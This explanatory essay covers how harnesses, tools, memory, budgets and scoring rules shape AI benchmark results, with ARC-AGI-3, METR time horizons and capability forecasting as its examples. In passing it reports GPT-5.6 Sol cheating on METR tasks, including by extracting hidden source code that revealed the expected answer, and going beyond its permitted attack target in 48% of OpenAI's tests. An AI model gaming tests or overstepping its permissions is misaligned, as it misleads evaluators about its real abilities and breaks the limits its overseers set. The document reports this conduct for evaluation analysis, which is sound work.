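| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 |

For five of the seven models, the judge more often preferred the solution written without the interpreter. The exceptions are o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models that gained most from the tool. By this measure, o4-mini's 19.3-point gain in correct answers, the largest of any model, didn't come with worse reasoning.

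Two other measures did show a decline for o4-mini. With the interpreter, its solutions omitted 47.6% of the steps in the reference solutions, compared with 45.5% without it. A separate model trained to check mathematical steps also gave the solutions written with the interpreter lower scores. But Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that counting missing steps can penalize a valid solution that uses a different method. o4-mini also solved more problems with the interpreter, and the additional ones were probably harder to explain.

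In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. It used a program to try all the pairings for many sets. The program found three solutions, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini treated this as strong evidence that there were no others. The answer is correct, but the search alone doesn't prove it, because it can't rule out solutions larger than the sets the program tried.

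A short argument fills the gap. If the smallest number is n, the two products on one side add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), and the third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The two sides can be equal only if

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

This simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can't be larger than 6, and a program that checks the first six sets completes the proof. The interpreter made the search easy, but the model still had to prove that checking six sets was enough.

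Fatahi Bayat and colleagues partly corrected this habit by training GPT-4.1 to prefer solutions that use code to support a derivation. The judge preferred the retrained model's solutions to those of the original model with the interpreter 58.2% of the time. Accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, but scores from the step-checking model didn't improve. The weaker reasoning therefore seems to be at least partly due to training.

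One can object that none of this matters if the answer is right. Someone who needs a number and can check it has little use for the derivation. A model's written solution is also not a full record of how it found the answer, so a poor explanation doesn't prove that the model solved the problem poorly. A model that leaves a search to Python may omit steps because it didn't need them.

Some of the experiments with faulty tools support this objection. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where this could be traced, but about two thirds of those runs still passed. Kraishan found that silent errors didn't clearly change whether a task ended in the expected state. But that measure can miss errors, because the faults changed only the value the model received. An agent could leave the simulated account in the right state and still tell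 the user the wrong balance.

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term *corrupt success*, from Cao and colleagues, for a run that passes its test through a defective process. The defect matters little if someone can check the answer independently, but otherwise the reasoning is the main ground for believing the answer. A method that worked on one problem may also fail on the next. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. A model that tested those 40 cases with a program might conclude that the formula always gives a prime, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

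## Defining the system under test

The *system under test* is everything an evaluator holds fixed when measuring a result: the model, harness, tools, budget, environment and scoring rule. Changing any of these can turn a failure into a success. People who disagree about whether "the model" can do a task have often tested different systems. One may have run the model alone, while another gave it a code interpreter or 256 attempts.

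### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence for AI. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's *Standard* harness and 99.9% with its *Provider Adapter* harness. Both figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which appeared on the day OpenAI launched the model. Tools don't explain the gap, because ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off unless it states otherwise. The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember:

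- The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning.
- The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

OpenAI had tested these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In the official harness, Sol had to work out the game again before every action, using only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

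ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousands of dollars) | Provider Adapter cost (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
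| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When both runs use the same level, the gap is 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort. The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level, because a model that retains its reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This could be chance, because ARC Prize runs each condition only once. Another possibility is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

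### Which score is the fair one

ARC Prize considers the Standard score the right one for comparing models from different developers, because they all get the same interface. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Decoder reported another reason given at the benchmark's launch, that the test should measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a harness for it.

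OpenAI objects that it trains its models to reason privately and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, retain this reasoning. On this view, a harness that discards the reasoning tests the model under conditions that users rarely encounter.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI here. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. In the Standard harness, a model can fail because it can't work out the game or because it takes poor notes, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. Astra went from 62.7% to 98.6% at the same effort level, which suggests that most of its remaining failures came from poor notes.

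But ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness. If every developer supplies its own memory software, a difference between two scores may come from that software rather than the models.

François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, applied a different standard when he responded to OpenAI's July results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses.

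OpenAI claimed in its launch post that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, but this is true only of the Provider Adapter harness. Many news reports compared this score with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. The Next Web's launch coverage did the same, as its later article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

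The article also reported that OpenAI had cited the 99.9% score when declaring that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize declined to make that claim for either score, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

Other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness beside each score, so it would be a mistake to compare these figures with Astra's 62.7%. The four scores are within three points of each other and a single run can vary, so they don't establish which model is best. The test still separates the leading models from smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82%.

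### Harnesses built for one kind of task

People can put much more into a harness than memory. ARC-AGI-1, an older test from the same series, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, gave 400 of these tasks to DeepSeek V3.2 with its thinking mode off, using four set-ups:

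1. The model answered directly.
2. The model wrote out a structured chain of thought first.
3. Several *explorer* agents described patterns in the grids. A *definer* agent then turned their findings into a Python function, and the harness ran it on the example pairs to see whether it worked.
4. The definer could also send out new explorers when its function failed.

The model solved 15.5% of the tasks directly and 30.0% with chain of thought. The explorers and definer together solved 57.5% at a cost of $0.25 per task, and the version that could start exploring again solved 67.25% at $0.62. (Both of these scores count a task as solved if either of two submitted answers is correct.)

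The weights were the same throughout, so testing only direct answers would have greatly underestimated what an agent with this model can do. To find the source of the gain, Moghe and Chin removed the definer's scratchpad, which lowered the score by 5.75 points. Preventing the definer from revising a function after it failed on the examples lowered the score by only 0.75 points. Revision evidently helps little if the explorers have misunderstood the pattern. Fresh exploration gets around this problem, and about three quarters of the tasks that only the fourth set-up solved involved fresh exploration.

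This harness includes some human knowledge of the test. Moghe and Chin decided that the agents should look for patterns before writing code and use the example pairs as a check. They trained nothing on ARC tasks, but Chollet's rule would still prohibit the harness. Its advantage might also be smaller if the model's own thinking mode were on.

A harness can contain so much knowledge of one task that it is useless for others. The Decoder described tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score depended heavily on the harness's designers already knowing how to win that game.

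NVIDIA's agent system AVO is harder to classify. NVIDIA developed it to optimize software that runs on graphics chips, and reported that it scored 100 on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5 as its model. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA adapted the interface for the games but kept the underlying agent the same.

Opus 5 had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the subtitle of NVIDIA's post presents the new result as a rise from 30% to 100%. NVIDIA warns in the post that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The two tests differed in their games, reasoning setting and much else. NVIDIA used the public games, which anyone can play and adjust a system to, whereas ARC Prize's figure comes from games it keeps largely secret.

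AVO gave Opus 5 no images, only a 64 × 64 grid of text symbols for each screen. VISTA, another system for the same games, gave Opus 5 pictures in its main configuration. Both systems completed all 183 levels, AVO in 6,624 actions and VISTA in 7,542, but they differ in too many other ways to show which kind of input is better. A text-only view was evidently enough for these games, because the grid keeps everything that matters in them, whereas a caption of a photograph usually leaves out something that matters.

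### What a result should specify

A result is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states at least the following. Most of the examples come from experiments described earlier.

| What to specify | An example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Weights and reasoning effort | Astra's Standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the effort level. |
| Prompts | A warning that the calculator might be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%. |
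| Tools and permissions | Four models failed the nine-disk Tower of Hanoi in text and solved it when they could run Python. |
| Memory | Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. |
| Perception channel | A model can't find the chipped mug if it gets a caption that leaves out the chip. |
| Attempts | Qwen3-8B with Python solved 51.3% of hard mathematics problems in one attempt and 82.0% in 256. |
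| Money and time | Spending $0.62 per task instead of $0.25 went with a rise from 57.5% to 67.25% on ARC-AGI-1. |
| Human help | AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems after people had translated them into Lean. |
| Safeguards | A filter may block a request that the model could otherwise fulfil. |
| Network access | An agent needs it to find out today's weather in Vienna. |
| Scoring rule | A model that is unsure gains by guessing if errors cost nothing, but may lose by it if they cost a point. |

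A description of the system under test should also include the set of tasks. The claim that Sol beat Opus 5 was based on Sol's score of 38.3% on the public games and Opus 5's score of 30.2% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, so the mismatch may have put Sol at a disadvantage, but the two scores don't establish which model is better.

The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. On FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics benchmark, two problems were reported solved within the fixed budget and five across all attempts. The lower figure indicates what to expect for a set amount of effort. To interpret the higher one, we would need to know how many attempts failed and what they cost. Extra attempts help a user only if something, such as a proof checker, can identify the correct answers.

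Budgets also need to match what the evaluator spent. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's reported runs cost more, and the most expensive cost almost five times the cap. If ARC Prize had stopped the runs at the cap, the scores would probably have been lower.

The choice of scoring rule can change which of two agents ranks higher. OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate a computer, distinguishes full completion of a task from partial credit. As an invented example, suppose agent A completes 80% of the steps in every task but never finishes one, while agent B finishes 60% of the tasks and completes no steps in the rest. A leads 80 to 60 with partial credit, but B leads 60 to 0 if only finished tasks count. Someone who wants an expense claim filed should choose B, though a developer might learn more from A's partial successes. Evaluators must also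 decide how to score runs in which the agent cheated, and this decision affects METR's measurements of model capabilities.

The evaluator should state which safeguards each system in a comparison ran with. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task go beyond the target they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI states that condition only for Sol. If Astra also ran without safeguards, the model itself behaved much better, but if it ran with them, they may account for part of the difference.

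Human scores also need to be defined. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but a player loses points for wasted actions as well as for unfinished levels. OpenAI estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score only 48% on the public set.

Even the cost of a human player depends on what one counts. ARC Prize paid testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game before bonuses. When it counted only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity, the cost was less than a tenth of a cent.

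Specifications can also change while a company prepares a launch. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. The reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, harness and run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when someone repeats an evaluation under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, last-minute work before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a figure.

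### Matching the system to the question

The right specification depends on the purpose of the evaluation. To find out what the weights contribute, an evaluator should change one part of the system at a time and keep the rest fixed. Testing the model with as little around it as possible can mislead if the developers trained the model to rely on the missing part. ARC Prize's two harnesses are informative together because they measure Astra with and without its retained reasoning.

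To determine which model is better, a test should give every model the same tasks, budget, tools and scoring rule. But an identical interface doesn't guarantee equal treatment. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute over Sol's score was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Alternatively, each model can be run in the harness its developer recommends, under the same cost limit. This compares products more than models, which may be what a buyer wants. Either way, the test must be hard enough to reveal differences. Astra's Provider Adapter scores range from 96.7% to 99.9%, so they barely distinguish even full reasoning effort from no reasoning.

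Measuring what a user can get requires testing the product on sale, with its safeguards, at a price the user would pay. The 99.9% result comes fairly close, because the Provider Adapter uses features that any developer can call. The run with reasoning effort at "none" doesn't, because OpenAI doesn't offer developers that setting for Astra. The same problem affects one of the figures changed in the launch post, Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The score rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and The Next Web reported that the higher number reflects a level of reasoning that customers can't buy. A user's results also depend on how many attempts they can inspect.

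*What the best-resourced user could get* is a question about the upper end. It calls for a custom harness, many attempts, expert help and, if the user might steal the weights or get around the filters, no safeguards. NVIDIA's 100 and the five FrontierMath Erdős problems are closer to this than the standard scores are. Even so, a test of this kind gives only a lower bound, since somebody may later build a better harness for the same weights. (A regulator may have to start from the legal definitions of "model" and "system" instead.)

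### Who deserves the credit

People disagree about how much of an agent's success with a tool to credit to the model. Gary Marcus thinks such successes vindicate *neurosymbolic AI*, which combines neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Python is a symbolic program, and it supplied the reliable execution that the networks in the Tower of Hanoi experiments lacked. Others consider using a tool well part of the model's own competence, because developers train the model to do it and the model has to recognize the problem, write the program and interpret the output.

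In most cases, these views agree about what happened. Marcus is right that the interpreter is symbolic and that the networks failed without it. But if any network connected to a symbolic program counts as neurosymbolic, then every agent with a code interpreter does, and its success isn't evidence for any particular design, such as building logical rules into the network itself.

Astra's behaviour in ARC-AGI-3 complicates the division between network and symbols. Without tools, it kept notes in its own shorthand. In an example from ARC Prize, one line records the turn count, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. This supports the idea that explicit symbols help with such problems, but the network itself invented and used the symbols, with no separate program applying rules to them.

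ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for finding a route, combat and the guards' patrols, then a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize advises readers to treat these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The model had made most of the tools itself, but people had supplied the interpreter that ran them.

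#### The extended mind

Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, whose memory is good, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. More generally, they argued that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in someone's head, we should also count it when it happens outside.

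"The Extended Mind" counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can find things in it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down. The paper doesn't claim that everything a person uses belongs to that person's mind.

The memory in the Provider Adapter harness fits these conditions quite well, because it is always available and comes from the model's own earlier reasoning. A search engine fits them badly, because a careful agent should check its results. The better an agent handles an unreliable tool, the less that tool resembles Otto's notebook, which he trusts without checking.

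Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a thinking process with being part of one. A mathematician may need a pencil to do a calculation, but that doesn't mean the pencil thinks. Adams and Aizawa also held that thinking involves representations whose meaning doesn't depend on convention, whereas the words in a notebook mean something only because people use them in a certain way.

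If they are right, Python isn't part of the model's mind. But their test may exclude the model too. The symbol grounding problem is about whether a language model's internal states mean anything apart from how people use and interpret them. Someone who thinks these states don't can't use this test to attribute the thinking to the model alone.

An evaluator can describe exactly what was connected to what, and measure that system, without deciding where the mind ends. A reader who agrees with Clark and Chalmers will predict the same scores as one who agrees with Adams and Aizawa.

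#### Dividing a score

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes part of a system to see what difference it makes. Suppose, with invented scores, that a model gets 20 points alone, a code interpreter gets 0 alone, and the two together get 85:

| | No interpreter | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| **No model** | 0 | 0 |
| **Model** | 20 | 85 |

The model scores 20 points alone, the interpreter scores 0 alone, and together they score 85. The other 65 points come from the combination. Removing the interpreter lowers the score by 65 points, and removing the model lowers it by 85. Crediting each part with the drop its removal causes would therefore assign 150 points, when there are only 85 to divide.

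The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the parts could arrive:

- If the model comes first, it adds 20 and the interpreter then adds 65.
- If the interpreter comes first, it adds 0 and the model then adds 85.

The model's average is (20 + 85) / 2 = 52.5 and the interpreter's is (65 + 0) / 2 = 32.5, which add up to 85. The rule splits the 65 shared points equally, but this is a convention, and nothing in the experiment shows that an equal split is correct.

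The split even depends on how we count the parts. Suppose we count the harness that connects the model to the interpreter as a third part, and that the 65 points require all three. The rule then gives each part a third of those points. The model's share falls from 52.5 to about 41.7 points, and the interpreter and the harness get about 21.7 each, although the system and its score haven't changed.

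The designer of the harness raises the same difficulty. In the Duke tests, the 97.1% score required both people's knowledge of the game and the model that acted on it. Running the harness on an unfamiliar game was more useful than dividing the credit for that score, because it showed that the success depended on knowledge of one game.

Comparing two models with and without a tool is also often more useful than removing the model. In Song and colleagues' Blocks World test, DeepSeek-R1 solved two more of the 30 puzzles than DeepSeek-V3 when neither had tools, but 24 more when both had a Python interpreter. A researcher who tested them only in text would have thought them about equally good and could easily have picked the wrong one for an agent.

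## Consequences for capability forecasts

A forecaster who looks only at what models can do in text may misjudge future agents. Theorems and test results apply to particular models or kinds of model, while a forecast is usually about whatever system people will have built by some date, including its tools.

### When a limit should lower a forecast

A limit on language-only models should lower a forecast about agents if it applies to every computer or affects a step that only the model can do. It shouldn't lower the forecast if a tool or the harness can take over the affected step.

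Because the halting problem is undecidable, no agent will be able to tell for every program whether it will run forever, but a forecast that agents will find most of the endless loops in ordinary business software could still be correct.

An agent working alone on an open research question has to decide whether its experiments have answered it. Python can run the experiments, but for now only the model can make this decision, and no program can reliably check it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents and found that they decided badly. This should lower forecasts about agents that do research alone, though more for next year than for 2035, because the finding is about present models and is not a proven limit.

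Forecasts for agents that use tools shouldn't treat searching a network as a limit. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a harness running a search can solve problems that a model with a short chain of thought can't. The proof assumes that some problems in a class called NL lie outside TC⁰, the small class that limits what a transformer can compute when it answers immediately. A typical NL problem is deciding whether a railway network connects two given stations, which a harness can solve by visiting the stations one by one and keeping a list of them. In the paper's experiments, models trained to work without the harness performed worse than the original system at the same size, though larger models or longer chains of thought could narrow or close the gap.

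A step that only the model can do also limits the gains from better tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research project succeeds only if an agent gets both the engineering and the research decisions right, and that it does so 50% and 10% of the time, independently. The agent then succeeds 5% of the time. Tools that raise its engineering success rate to 99% would raise its overall success rate only to 9.9%, while a model that makes the right research decisions 50% of the time would raise it to 25% with the original tools.

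### What tools are worth in training compute

Many forecasts extrapolate from the growth of training compute, the amount of computation that developers spend on training a model. Tools and harnesses can improve a system with little or no further training, so these forecasts need some way to include them. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the *compute-equivalent gain*, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. In principle, one calculates it like this:

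1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Add the tool or other enhancement and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In practice, Davidson and colleagues used published results and often got only a lower bound on the gain. For example, chain of thought improved the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Both versions were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about nine times the compute, and the gain from chain of thought was equivalent to at least about a ninefold increase in training compute.

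| Enhancement | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 | Unchanged |
| Toolformer | Translation | No significant gain | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Long answers to questions | About 13 | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | School word problems | About 9 | Up to 10 times |
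| LATS (an agent that searches over possible actions) | Programming | More than 10 | About 80 times |

Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above five, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

To convert a gain into time, let G be the gain and g the factor by which training compute grows each year. The enhancement is then worth

log G / log g

years of growth. A gain of 10 with compute growing five times a year gives log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a growth rate of 4.1 times a year, which makes the same gain worth 1.6 years. It also cites an estimate that better training methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.83 each year. If both trends continue independently, effective compute grows 11.6 times a year, and the gain is worth only about 11 months.

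This doesn't mean that adding a calculator moves AI forward by a year, because more training compute usually helps with many tasks at once. Toolformer didn't translate significantly better even with a translator among its tools. The measure also fails where tools make the most difference, because the gain is undefined if no amount of training would let the model do the task alone. Davidson and colleagues give the example of synthesizing chemicals with laboratory equipment, and another example is reporting today's weather in Vienna.

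Their figures come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and more recent work only partly replaces them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* applies the measure to training methods rather than tools. It finds that gains depend strongly on how much compute a model uses, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one estimate of capability and examines how much less compute later models need to reach the same level, but it doesn't isolate what a tool or harness contributes.

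Other recent experiments measure harnesses without converting the result into compute. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses that all used GPT-4o on 300 software problems. The best harness solved 147, and the five solved 184 between them. *ReCreate* attributes the other 37 to the limits of the best harness, but using five harnesses also meant five attempts at each problem, and rerunning the best one would probably have solved some of those 37 too.

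Gains from a harness can be largest for weak models on easy tasks. In *AgentSynth* (2025), a harness with planning and self-checking roughly doubled the success of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 on the easiest computer tasks, but the hardest tasks stayed hard even for stronger models. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that procedures supplied by developers still helped GPT-5.6 Sol, although an earlier study by the same group found that a better model or more reasoning effort often helped more. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that a harness will improve the next model's abilities by the same factor as the last one's.

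### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is the best-known measure of progress in agents. METR records how long people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks in a harness with tools. It fits a curve to the results that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

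The points on the chart are labeled only by model, but each one measures a model and a harness together. Extending the line therefore assumes that harnesses will keep improving about as much as they have so far. Adding a separate compute-equivalent gain for better harnesses would count part of the improvement twice.

An agent with a 12-hour horizon fails half of all 12-hour tasks, so the horizon doesn't mean it can be left alone for that long. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, which is one possible shape for METR's curve, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on 3-hour tasks, 90% on 80-minute tasks, and 99% only on tasks of about 7 minutes. Measured values show a similar gap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model than Opus 4.6, as three hours.

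The estimates also become very uncertain when a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mainly on the scoring rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

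| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so the standard method may underestimate Sol. Counting cheating as success credits it with work it didn't do, and leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three values robust. It also thinks the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so a different harness might have changed the result even under the same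 scoring rule.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

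### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on tests with clear right answers. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predictions, about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Its report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, says the median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. An earlier study by the institute found similar underestimates for three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

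A comment under the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five. Earlier models had together already solved three of them, though none had solved more than one. That makes the jump look less dramatic, but the forecast was still wrong by about five years. The result doesn't show why the experts were wrong. They may have given too much weight to known limits of language models, or just expected slower progress in general.

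Forecasters close to the field also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, which alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times. According to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

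The evidence for that estimate is hard to assess, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the overall figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also exaggerate the real improvement.

### Forecasts that were too high

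Success on tasks with a clear right answer can also make agents look more capable than they are. Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two research papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One studied the personas that language models adopt, and the other studied how to detect when new tabular data differ from a model's training data. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 for the model, further computing power for experiments and full web access. The papers' authors then reviewed its work.

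The agents did all the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the harness. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was judgment. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both ended with more than half of the budget for the model unspent.

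Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the original harness is unlikely to be the main cause. But the evidence consists of only five runs, including two pilots, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The results count against forecasts that infer research ability from engineering ability, but two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at research in general.

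Some predictions in the study were also too pessimistic. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but they didn't. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and two rejections don't show that this was too high.

Naam's evidence comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI published how often its models completed internal research tasks without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would need. The models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, compared with METR's three hours for Mythos Preview. In a November update, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam calculated that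 estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer.

These figures aren't directly comparable. The benchmark figure in the November comparison was extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured directly. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's and Google's times are for specialists, the gaps could shrink to about three and four times. Even the shortest tasks at OpenAI succeeded only 86% of the time, so a few unclear requests or broken tools can shorten an 80% horizon considerably. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this, and his conclusions changed little. A real gap probably remains, but its size is very uncertain.

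METR also found a gap on a task that a program can score. The *NanoGPT speedrun* is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spent roughly $2,500 on each 1% improvement. METR tested six models with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that the models were cheaper than people only at budgets no higher than $3,300. The human cost is a rough estimate based partly on interviews with two contributors.

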